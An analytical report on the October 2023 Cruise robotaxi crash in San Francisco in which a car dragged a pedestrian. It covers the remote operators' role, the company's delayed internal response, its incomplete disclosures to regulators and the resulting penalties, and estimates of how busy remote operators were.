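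There is better evidence that operators could keep a stationary car in place. Emergency crews arrived between 9:33 and 9:38 p.m., and at 9:37 an operator began talking to them through the car. According to a partial transcript, the responders told the operator several times to keep the car where it was, asking the operator to disable it, power it down, keep it parked and make sure it would not move. The DMV later asked Cruise for video up to the point when police told the remote assistant to "disable the autonomous technology". The responders and the department evidently believed that an operator could immobilise a car. A former operator also told Mathews about trying to get a car moving while a man sat on its hood, so operators had some influence over when a stopped car set off.

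Keeping a parked car still is much easier than stopping one that is pulling over, because the operator has time to think and can ask people at the scene. It is also the only protective task the operators are known to have attempted that night. The car's cameras recorded bystanders looking underneath it and making phone calls, and emergency dispatchers received their first alert at 9:31. If the operators had no command for a moving car, every figure in the table's last column falls to zero, and they could not have used anything they saw or heard during the pullover to help the woman until it was over.

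## How word of the dragging travelled from the operators to management

After the car stopped, the operators could still help by reporting what they had seen. Emergency crews needed to know that a woman was trapped under the car, and Cruise's managers needed to know that the car had dragged her. The crews arrived within minutes, apparently without a call from Cruise. The managers learned of the dragging the next morning, after an engineer had worked it out on his own.

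### The emergency call

According to the San Francisco Fire Department, dispatchers received the first alert at 9:31 p.m., two minutes after the impact. Koopman says it came from a bystander. The page he cites gives the time of the alert but doesn't identify the caller. He is probably right, though, because the car's cameras recorded bystanders on their phones. He found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the dispatchers.

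Quinn Emanuel's lawyers were investigating Cruise's disclosures to regulators, so they might not have mentioned a call from Cruise to emergency services. But Cruise's draft report to NHTSA, which Luu reproduces, says only that police and medical services "were called to the scene". If Cruise had made the call, it would have had good reason to say so.

The operators in Arizona didn't call emergency services, but this probably delayed the woman's rescue only slightly. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her at 9:40, and a call from Arizona straight after the impact could have brought them about two minutes sooner. Koopman objects that Cruise "got lucky" that somebody else called. On an empty street, the operators might have been the only people who knew that anyone was hurt.

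At 9:37, the responders spoke to an operator through the car and asked the operator to keep it still. By then, at least one person in the control room presumably knew that a woman was trapped.

### Two hours as a minor collision

At 9:49, nine minutes after firefighters had freed the pedestrian, the incident response team rated the crash "Sev-1", the grade for a minor collision. The next grade up, "Sev-0", covered a "major vehicle incident with moderate to major injury or fatality to any party". The crash clearly met that definition, but the company did not raise the rating until 11:31.

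Koopman calls the first rating unexplained but also suggests that it came from the remote staff. He bases this suggestion on the phrase "minor collision" in Cruise's notes, which more likely refers to the car's automatic ranking. The incident team may have adopted that ranking. If so, the mistake that sent the car forward also slowed the company's response, but nothing published confirms this.

The rating affected how many people Cruise paged. Within 20 minutes of the crash, the incident team paged employees and opened a video call and a Slack channel, together known as the War Room. About 20 people joined at first, and Cruise paged up to 200 more after the upgrade. Vogt, the chief executive, joined at 11:55, almost two and a half hours after the crash. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists the quick paging among the things that went well.

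But the people in the War Room were working from the 14-second clip, which showed the Nissan's part in the crash and ended before the pullover. News reports were blaming the Cruise car alone, and the clip proved them wrong. By 10:04, with the crash still rated as minor, Cruise had made a slowed-down version for reporters. Quinn Emanuel found that the War Room focused almost exclusively on correcting the coverage when it should have been working out how the crash happened. At 12:15 a.m. Cruise held an online meeting with more than 140 invitees, mainly to share updates and discuss media strategy. At 12:53 it issued a public statement that did not mention the pullover, because its drafters did not know about it.

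### Where the evidence sat

Cruise and its contractors already had evidence that the car had moved after the impact, and they gathered more overnight. The table shows when a Cruise employee is first known to have consulted each source.

| Evidence | Available from | First known use by an employee | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the assistance session | 9:29 p.m. | 3:45 a.m. | Over 6 hours |
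| The operators' memories | 9:29 p.m. | 10 October | 8 days |
| Photographs of the road | Soon after 10:17 p.m. | 5:11 a.m. at the earliest | Nearly 7 hours |
| Full Video | 2:14 a.m. | 6:28 a.m. | Over 4 hours |

One of the contractors Cruise sent to the scene saw blood and pieces of skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. Contractors usually uploaded such material to Slack, but Cruise told him to bring his company phone to one of its buildings instead. He believed the instruction was meant to protect the woman's privacy.

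The photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. Employees began opening the database at 5:11, and more than 100 eventually did, but Cruise could not tell whether any of them had looked at the photographs. Even if they had, the blood on the road could show them that the car had carried the pedestrian along, but not that it had stopped and then moved again. The car had travelled about 24 feet while braking after the impact, assuming it slowed evenly, and another 20 feet during the pullover.

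The Full Video showed exactly that, but Cruise had to get the car back before it could download the recording. It gave the police the 14-second clip in exchange for permission to take the car instead of having it impounded. The car was back at a Cruise building by 1:30 a.m. Cruise's system gave the recording high priority and had it ready at 2:14, but the system didn't notify staff until it had processed all the car's data. Somebody posted a link to the video in the War Room at 6:28.

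By then Matthew Wood had found the answer in the remote assistance data. Nothing published suggests that anyone had asked him to check. Wood, who lives in the Eastern time zone, woke at about 3 a.m. Pacific time to a request from the government affairs team for a shortened clip of the Nissan's impact, and delivered it at 3:21. At 3:45 he posted his message about the Cruise car's second movement in the War Room's Slack channel, which had 77 employees in it.

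Quinn Emanuel identified no Cruise employee who had opened the data before Wood. Koopman warns that this finding is easy to misread, because the operators were contractors and may well have seen the same data hours earlier.

The crisis management team discussed the dragging at 6:00 a.m. West passed the news to Vogt and five other leaders at 6:25. In his recorded reply, Vogt asked whether Cruise should simulate what its own car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". A senior leadership meeting at 6:45 also covered the dragging, and 109 people attended the two meetings, along with employees in five conference rooms. But the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he first learned of the dragging around noon.

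### Whether the operators knew

If Koopman is right that the remote staff seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, Cruise's contractors knew of it more than six hours before Wood did. The interview notes do not confirm this, since they mention bumps and the car pulling over but not a person under the moving car.

There is better evidence that the remote staff could have worked out by about 9:40 that the car had dragged the pedestrian. One of them had seen the car move, and the operator who spoke to the responders had presumably learned that somebody was trapped. Anyone who knew both facts had good reason to suspect dragging, but nobody has established whether one person knew both or whether the operators shared what they knew. According to Mathews's *Fortune* article, the internal investigation could not determine exactly what the team saw.

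Quinn Emanuel wrote that, apart from the contractor's photographs and videos, it knew of no "conclusive evidence" that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging on the night of 2 October. This is compatible with Koopman's claim, which was about contractors rather than employees. It also provides little information about the people most likely to have known. The lawyers had good reason to be careful with second-hand notes, but the operators' silence does not show that they knew nothing.

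The lawyers also had to weigh the vague memories of two interviewees, who recalled people discussing the dragging on the War Room's video call but could not name them. One said the discussion must have been before 4:00 a.m., when his shift ended. (Luu's summary mistakenly has "after 4:00am".) Wood had posted his message at 3:45, so the discussion could have taken place in the next fifteen minutes, even if no one on the call knew about the dragging before his message.

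### Why nobody asked them

As contractors, the operators were not part of the incident response team, and no published account describes a set procedure for them to report what they had seen. Koopman notes that neither Quinn Emanuel's lawyers nor Cruise explained this gap. He acknowledges that the operators and the response team may have exchanged messages that the Quinn Emanuel report does not describe.

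Cruise had a playbook for Sev-0 events. It set out the roles of an incident commander and the leadership teams, and divided the work into phases, from mobilising staff and stabilising the scene to recovery in the weeks afterwards. At least one interviewee said that staff "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive", and Quinn Emanuel thought other facts supported this. Koopman calls this a missed opportunity and notes that nobody mentions training or rehearsals. But Quinn Emanuel's outline of the playbook does not include questioning the operators, so staff could have followed it and still not learned what the operators saw.

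Quinn Emanuel writes in its recommendations that Cruise spoke to the operators only "weeks later", but the interviews took place on 10 and 12 October, eight and ten days after the crash. Before those interviews, Wood assured NHTSA that remote assistance could detect a trapped pedestrian, though there is no sign that anyone had asked the operators whether they had detected this one.

The interviews also came too late for the crisis management team. Vogt and West had closed the War Room on the evening of 3 October, less than 24 hours after the crash, and the team never met about it again. Some employees proposed that a smaller group keep meeting. Bleich supported the idea, but nobody acted on it.

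### What the lawyers and Koopman proposed

Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise revise its incident protocol and contact the remote operators after a crash to help establish the facts. It wanted information from contractors at the scene to reach leaders promptly, and it wanted a small crisis team with somebody clearly in charge. It also suggested adding investigators or former police officers to the incident response team as employees rather than contractors, so that Cruise could oversee and train them properly. It did not suggest the same for the operators. *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024) reported that Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and recommendations.

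Koopman proposes giving the operators more responsibility, including alerting emergency services immediately whenever they have any reason to believe a collision may have injured someone. The response plan should specify what they tell the incident team, with injuries and other bad news given prominence, and they should keep a log as they go. He also wants companies to rehearse their plans and preserve evidence such as communication logs.

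Koopman's proposals fit this crash better than Quinn Emanuel's remedy, which depends on somebody in the incident team remembering to ask the operators, and nobody did on 2 October. A required report would not depend on anyone asking, though it could contain only what the operators had noticed. A standard question about whether the car had moved after the impact would probably have revealed what the second operator saw. A log might also have shown when the operators connected and what they told the incident team, both of which are still unclear.

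### The decision to keep the fleet running

Cruise's cars stayed on the road through the night. At 9:05 the next morning, staff preparing to brief NHTSA drafted an answer in case officials asked whether Cruise had stopped its fleet: "We have not changed the posture of the fleet." They also planned to say they had found no fault in the car's response. Senior leaders are not known to have discussed grounding the fleet until 12:40 p.m., when engineers showed them a chart of the car's movements and told them the car had dragged the pedestrian.

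Vogt and West decided at that meeting to keep the cars running because of the fleet's safety record. The best argument for their decision is that such an unusual sequence was unlikely to recur before a fix was ready. But the record, which covered more than five million miles, was evidence only of how rarely a car ended up in that situation. The car had pulled over as designed, so other cars running the same software could make the same mistake in the same situation.

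Vogt and West decided to keep Cruise's driverless cars running more than three weeks before the company had estimated how often such a collision might recur. Koopman recommends that companies stop operations for a safety review after any major event, and thinks that doing so here could have earned Cruise some credibility with regulators. The cars kept running in San Francisco for another three weeks, until the DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

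## The suspension, the investigations and the penalties

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard that the car had dragged the pedestrian by the time the company began briefing officials on the morning of 3 October 2023. Nobody from Cruise volunteered this information in four meetings and a phone call that day. Three weeks later the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise staff had not volunteered it. The fines that followed totaled a little over $2 million, all for incomplete or false information.

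### What each agency controlled

The DMV had issued Cruise two driverless permits, one for testing and one for deployment, or offering the cars to the public. The car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) controlled paid rides. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) described the two agencies' powers over the cars as overlapping. The city had asked the commission to make the companies meet safety requirements before letting their fleets grow.

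NHTSA is the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, oversees recalls and collects crash reports. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 covers crashes of cars with automated driving systems. Under that order, as described in NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise, a company must report certain crashes within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and report again the following month if it learns anything material. Each report must describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

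Cruise sent the DMV no comparable report. The company had concluded that the department's form for describing a collision applied only to cars on a testing permit, so it sent a form that covered only insurance. The DMV therefore relied heavily on what Cruise's staff chose to tell and show its officials about the crash.

### The briefings of 3 October

Cruise's staff planned to give officials a short description of the crash, play the Full Video and wait for questions. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". Matthew Wood played it from his home computer, and his internet connection kept failing.

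| Officials | Time | What Cruise showed | Whether the dragging came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | Full Video, twice, over a poor connection | The mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Full Video, but the end did not play | No |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | In dispute | No |
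| CPUC, by phone | About 12:30 p.m. | Nothing | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m. | Full Video, up to six times, with no trouble | Yes, because officials asked |

NHTSA had asked in advance whether the remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped, and Cruise's team expected to have to explain the movement. As the team prepared, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called it the "biggest issue candidly". The team chose the Full Video over the 14-second clip because they did not want NHTSA to accuse them of hiding anything.

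The recording froze or went blank during the meeting. At least two participants also remembered Wood pausing it after the impact to take questions and never restarting it. After Wood told the officials that remote assistance could detect a trapped pedestrian, someone said that the last thing you would want is to move with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's participants disagree about whether Wood or the NHTSA official said this first.

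Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark was about keeping the car still while firefighters freed the woman. That is plausible, since the conversation had turned to the responders' instructions to the remote operator. But the officials had not seen the end of the recording and could easily have concluded that the car never moved with her underneath. NHTSA's question about the remote assistant gave Cruise a natural opportunity to explain the dragging, because a full answer would have covered what the car did while she was trapped. Cruise's staff did not worry about the remark until 23 October, when they heard that the DMV might suspend the company.

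After the meeting, Cruise lawyer Andrew Rubenstein told a colleague that the recording had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the complete version, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m.

Accounts conflict on what the DMV saw. Its officials remember footage that ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise participant agrees. Several others believe the DMV saw the whole recording at least once. Wood said his media player's history listed only the Full Video, though a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive.

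At a later meeting, on 13 October, Wood played a different recording, and a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The remark supports Cruise only weakly, because both the Full Video and the 14-second clip, which ended before the pullover, had nine views.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the Full Video, or tried to, and that the poor connection had probably hidden the dragging. The lawyers also thought the dispute didn't matter, because nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Wood reportedly came closest when mentioning that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". An official who knew the term might have understood that the car had tried to pull over, but not that a woman was underneath it.

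Cruise's staff did not meet to prepare for the afternoon session with city officials, whom some of them saw as adversaries likely to leak information. The connection worked, and the officials noticed the car's second movement. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was.

By then, Cruise's engineers had shown senior leaders their analysis of the dragging. The leaders could have contacted NHTSA and the DMV that afternoon to correct the earlier briefings, but Quinn Emanuel found that nobody did. Several people told the lawyers they had heard that a Cruise employee felt relieved after the DMV meeting, and one quoted the employee as saying "we dodged a bullet".

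### How the DMV came to suspend the permits

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for a nine-camera recording of the crash and its aftermath. Cruise did not send one, and three days later it showed the department a nine-minute recording with only six camera views. DMV officials insisted on seeing the Full Video, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

At a meeting about other business on 16 October, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A Highway Patrol official told the company that it had an "affirmative duty" to disclose information even when nobody asked for it. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president, phoned her contact at the Highway Patrol that evening and afterwards believed she had repaired the relationship.

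On the morning of 24 October, Vogt phoned the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, and personally appealed for more time. The suspension took effect that day.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the testing permit gave two grounds. The first was that the car, by pulling over with the pedestrian underneath, had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. The DMV inferred that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian. The car had been running on the other permit, but the DMV thought the driverless test cars might have the same weakness.

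The second ground for the suspension was Cruise's failure on 3 October to disclose the pullover. The DMV wrote that the omission had hindered its ability to judge the cars' safety effectively and in time. It had learned of the pullover from another government agency, which it did not name.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the suspension of both permits. It cited a rule that applies when a manufacturer has "misrepresented" safety information, a more serious accusation than failing to disclose it, and another that applies when the department finds vehicles unsafe for the public's operation. The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers. The company could request a hearing within 60 days, but a request would not pause the suspension.

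### What the DMV asked about remote operators

The DMV did not mention remote operators in the order for the testing permit, although its officials had asked on 16 October whether remote assistance was connected when the car moved. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. Quinn Emanuel summarised what the department wanted from the company:

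- a root cause analysis of the crash
- any changes Cruise had made, with a demonstration of how it had tested and validated them
- changes to its safety procedures and its analysis of hazards to vulnerable road users
- updates to training on those procedures and on interactions with vulnerable road users
- a detailed explanation of why it had not initially shared complete and unedited data
- any new procedures for sharing such data
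- a full analysis of whether the car's actions after its first stop posed an unreasonable risk
- everything it had given NHTSA for the federal investigation

None of these items mentioned remote staff. The items on procedures and training were broad enough to cover them, and a thorough answer would have explained what a remote operator should do after a collision with a pedestrian. But Cruise could have answered by describing only its software and its support staff on the street. The root cause analysis did not make Cruise address remote staff either, because Exponent's engineers had investigated the car and not the control room in Arizona.

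The DMV did not include on its list the question of whether an operator could stop another dragging, though it also needed to know this to decide whether the cars could return to the road. The omission is understandable, since the car had moved off before anyone connected to it and no operator had caused the dragging.

### The commission's case

The commission's complaint began with the phone call of 3 October, when José Alvarado, a government affairs manager at Cruise, spoke to Ashlyn Kong, a CPUC analyst. He followed talking points that left out the pullover. Alvarado says he offered to show Kong the Full Video and she declined. Kong said in a sworn declaration that he made no such offer. Alvarado and Raman both referred to an offer in internal messages in October, before the dispute began, which supports Alvarado's account.

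On 5 October the commission sent Cruise a formal request for information and gave it two weeks to respond. Cruise answered on the last day. It attached the Full Video and wrote that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition by "pulling out of the lane", but did not write that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

In December the commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. It accused the company of withholding information for 15 days, then misleading the public in a blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with its regulators. Even if Alvarado did offer the recording, he left the dragging out of his account of the crash.

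In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to give the commission more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions. A judge refused Cruise's request for mediation and ordered the company to have a witness with personal knowledge of Quinn Emanuel's report attend a hearing. Later that year, the commission approved a settlement that required Cruise to pay $112,500.

### The federal cases

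NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, two of which the agency knew about only from social media. The investigation began before Cruise recalled its collision software and was still open when NHTSA announced its settlement over the crash reports in September 2024.

The settlement concerned the reports that Cruise had to file under the Standing General Order. A paralegal drafted the first on 3 October without knowing about the dragging. He also prepared the second, due a week later, and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in these reports on 3 November, after General Motors had urged it to. Some Cruise staff argued that NHTSA wanted a description of only the collision, but the agency's instructions expressly asked for "post-crash details".

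Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also had to give NHTSA a plan for better crash reporting, meet the agency every quarter and send it regular reports for two years, which NHTSA could extend to three. By the time of the agreement, Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

In November 2024, Cruise settled the most serious case, a criminal one, through a deferred prosecution agreement. In such an agreement, a company admits to a charge and the government holds off prosecuting as long as the company keeps to the terms. Prosecutors announced the settlement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme, cooperate with government investigations and report to prosecutors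 annually for three years.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the Full Video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials the same afternoon. Cruise would probably have done neither if it had planned to hide the dragging from the DMV.

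Ten months later Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with a finding that intent was not proven, although the two conclusions rest on almost the same facts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California accepted that Cruise's staff had tried to show NHTSA the dragging and that technical problems had stopped them. It based its charge on the written report instead.

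Quinn Emanuel's explanation is also weakest for that report. The lawyers stressed that Cruise had left the job to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. But he had sent his draft for approval to Fenrick and Rubenstein, who had both attended the NHTSA meeting and knew that the car had moved. The draft went through several edits before filing, including a change from "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

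These facts rule out ignorance as an excuse for the people who reviewed the report, but they do not prove a plan to deceive. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., almost an hour after sending NHTSA a recording that showed what the report left out. Cruise also had a strong reason to accept the charge regardless of its employees' intent, because it would otherwise have faced criminal prosecution.

The admission therefore settles the company's responsibility but adds little evidence about what any individual was thinking. It does show that Quinn Emanuel's finding was not an exoneration. The lawyers wrote only that the evidence they had reviewed so far did not establish intent, and they had not interviewed any of the officials on the other side.

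### What the penalties left alone

The three payments total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum beside the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. The suspension hurt the company far more, because it ended driverless service in its main market. By January 2024, eleven employees involved in the briefings had left and Cruise had cut its workforce by 24 percent. In December 2024, weeks after the criminal settlement, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and concentrate on driver assistance for its own cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The crash was therefore not the only reason Cruise ended, though it had kept the company from running driverless service in San Francisco for a year.

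NHTSA's settlement came closest to oversight of how Cruise ran its fleet. It required Cruise to report the number of cars and the miles they drove in each postal district, software changes, traffic violations and the benchmarks Cruise used to judge safety. Cruise also had to report how the cars were operating, such as whether the automated driving system was on and whether a "fallback safety operator" was present. The settlement did not require Cruise to report how many remote operators were on duty, how quickly they connected or what they could make a car do, though Cruise might have included such figures among its benchmarks.

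The prosecutors' announcement contains nothing about remote staffing either, and Cruise's January offer to the commission was limited to data about its cars. The federal and commission penalties were for defective disclosure, so the remedies dealt mainly with disclosure. Only the DMV's suspension was based partly on how the car had behaved, and the department did not mention the operators in its order on the testing permit.

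### California's rules since then

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted regulations that set licensing qualifications for remote operations staff, with permitting and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, who do not steer the car. The department announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The California Assembly Transportation Committee called the regulations the most significant update since driverless permits began in 2018.

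The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International reported that some of the regulations applied immediately and that the DMV would phase in others over the following months. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists the emergency response provisions as in force since 1 July 2026.

Those provisions accompany AB 1777, a 2024 state law whose main duties also took effect in July 2026. The law lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and it requires a two-way voice link so that emergency crews beside a car can talk to a remote human operator. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reported that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

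The response limit would probably have changed little on 2 October 2023. Cruise's car already had a voice link, and responders were talking to an operator by 9:37 p.m., at most four minutes after the first of them arrived. The dragging had ended more than seven minutes before that, and a company could meet the limit without having anyone watching while a car drags someone.

Training could do more if it taught operators to recognise a trapped pedestrian and to report a collision without waiting to be asked. It would not make the video arrive sooner or give operators a way to stop a moving car. Licensing has the same limitation because it applies to the operator, not the equipment.

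The DMV also gained powers it lacked in 2023, when its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now limit a company's fleet size, or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. After a crash like this one, the department could impose such limits while it investigated, without having to choose between a full shutdown and an informal agreement with the company.

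The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes a stricter safety-case framework for all manufacturers and says the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis have not changed. For remote assistance, the safety case may matter more than the licences. If a company relies on remote staff to keep a car still after a collision, the DMV should expect its safety case to include evidence that they can.

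## How often Cruise cars asked for help and how many people answered

A remote operator can keep a car still after a collision only if one is free to answer it. An operator was evidently free on 2 October 2023, because the car seems to have connected before it came to rest. Whether Cruise could expect that every time depended on how often its cars asked for help, how long each request lasted and how many operators were on shift. Cruise gave its fullest account of these factors a month after the crash, in reply to a newspaper report.

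### The disclosures of November 2023

The New York Times published the first numbers on 3 November in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). The technology blog DSHR reproduces the main passages in *Robotaxi Economics* (2023). The newspaper reported that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and 1.5 operations workers for each car. Two people familiar with the operation said workers intervened to help a car every 2.5 to five miles.

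Vogt, still chief executive, answered within days on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* quotes his comments at length. He wrote that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time on average, "in complex urban environments". He did not dispute the newspaper's mileage figure, but said it counted how often the cars opened an assistance session. He saw little financial reason to push the 2 to 4 percent much lower, and thought it useful for people to review some situations.

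Cruise then sent CNBC more detail, which Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reported. A spokesperson said a car typically opened a session every four to five miles, and there was roughly one remote operator for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Common triggers were construction or a detour on the car's intended path, and objects the software needed help identifying. New operators passed background and driving record checks and had two weeks of training, which included classroom work and shadowing a live shift.

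| Figure | Who gave it | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per car | The New York Times | All operations staff |
| Help every 2.5–5 miles | Two people familiar with Cruise, to The New York Times | Sessions opened, according to Vogt |
| 2–4 percent of the time | Vogt | Time with a session open |
| A session every 4–5 miles | Cruise's spokesperson | Sessions opened |
| One operator per 15–20 cars | Cruise's spokesperson | Remote operators, presumably those on shift |

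### Why the figures differ

The two staffing figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, mostly because they count different people. The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle presumably includes those needed to clean, charge, repair and recover the driverless cars.

Shifts also explain some of the gap. Cruise's remote operators worked four ten-hour days a week, so keeping one seat filled around the clock took at least 4.2 people. If Cruise kept one seat filled for every 15 to 20 cars at all hours, it needed to employ 0.21 to 0.28 remote operators per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5 workers per car.

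The mileage figures barely conflict, since Cruise's range of four to five miles lies inside the newspaper's range of 2.5 to five, although Teslarati thought Cruise had "effectively corrected" the newspaper. The main disagreement was over the word "intervened", which implies that a worker did something each time. Vogt said that in many sessions the workers took no action.

Cruise cars called for help once every few miles, and those sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of their time on the road. The share of miles driven with a session open may have been much lower than 2 to 4 percent, because a car waiting at a blocked street covers no distance.

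Combining the two figures with an assumed speed gives a rough session length. At an average of 12 mph, a car covers four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is between 24 seconds and a minute. Vogt said that many sessions ended in seconds, so some of the others must have lasted several minutes. At the same speed, 15 to 20 cars would open 36 to 60 sessions an hour, so their operator would get a new one every minute or two.

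GM Authority (2022) reported in September 2022 that Cruise's cars relied on humans for less than 1 percent of driving time. In November 2023 Vogt gave a figure two to four times as high. This is not enough to conclude that the cars got worse, because the fleet had grown and was covering more of the city by then, and the earlier figure may have counted only the time when a person was actually helping.

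### What the critics concluded

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had doubted driverless cars since 2016, wrote *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* before Cruise had released its own figures. He compared the company to Theranos, the blood-testing firm that had sold investors a technology it did not have. He took the 1.5 workers to be "external operators", which Cruise's ratio of one operator to 15 or 20 cars contradicts. He also cautioned that nobody outside Cruise yet knew what the numbers referred to, and that the company might simply be very cautious and ask for help with things that hardly mattered.

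DSHR made a similar mistake by calling Cruise's operations staff "remote drivers", when most of them were probably not even remote operators. Its calculation was otherwise reasonable, because Cruise had to pay all these workers whatever their jobs. It added the cost of the vehicle to the pay of 1.5 workers per car, at an Uber driver's rate, and concluded that the robotaxi lost money compared with an ordinary Uber.

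Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, told Marcus that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving", because no company had disclosed how much it relied on them.

Vogt replied that the cars often called for help before they were certain they needed it, and that many sessions "are resolved by the AV itself before the human even looks at things". Many others, he said, were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed, while some took longer because an operator had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

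Vogt's explanation is plausible, and it rules out the idea that a human rescued each car every few miles. But he did not give the share of sessions that ended without a human. He also did not answer Marcus's main question of how the cars would have done on their own. To answer that, Cruise would have had to count the sessions in which an operator's response changed what the car did, and work out what the car would have done otherwise.

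Even a quick confirmation can be important. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator, and an answer of that kind may take only seconds to give.

### How busy one operator would be

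Cruise's figures allow a simple estimate of an operator's load. Suppose one operator serves 20 cars, and each car independently needs help 3 percent of the time. At any given moment, the chance that no car needs help is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹, or about 34 percent. The remaining 12 percent of the time, two or more cars need help and at least one has to wait.

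The figure falls to about 4 percent with 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time, and rises to 19 percent with 20 cars that each need help 4 percent of the time.

When a car has just hit somebody, the chance that its operator is already helping another car matters more. In the middle case, at least one of the other 19 cars would have a session open 44 percent of the time. Cruise could have reduced this problem by letting a collision interrupt routine calls, but the ratio of cars to operators does not show whether it did.

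The other remedy is to pool the operators, so that each new request goes to whoever is free. The table compares single operators with pools that have the same number of cars per person.

| Operators and cars | Time each car needs help | More cars need help than there are operators | No operator free for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 15 | 2% | 4% | 25% |
| 1 for 20 | 3% | 12% | 44% |
| 1 for 20 | 4% | 19% | 54% |
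| 10 for 200 | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 10 for 200 | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 20 for 400 | 3% | 1% | 2% |

At 3 percent, pooling operators helps a great deal. If 10 operators shared 200 cars, they would all be busy for about 8 percent of new requests. If 20 operators shared 400 cars, that would fall to about 2 percent, because a burst of requests in one part of the fleet tends to be offset by a quiet spell in another.

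The benefit of pooling operators shrinks quickly as cars need help more of the time. If each car needs help 4 percent of the time, 200 cars occupy an average of eight operators out of ten, and the pool is overloaded almost as often as a single operator would be. Small changes in how often the cars ask for help can therefore matter as much as the number of cars per operator.

These estimates may be too high, because some of the 2 to 4 percent was time when no human was looking. They may also be too low, because a car that waits for an answer stays in the queue, and Cruise's average doesn't separate out busy nights and difficult streets. Nothing published shows whether Cruise fully pooled its operators, though they all worked in one room.

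Research on larger fleets supports pooling remote operators. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a remote support centre as a queue and concluded that self-driving cars already performed well enough for such a centre to be substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by the researcher Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States.

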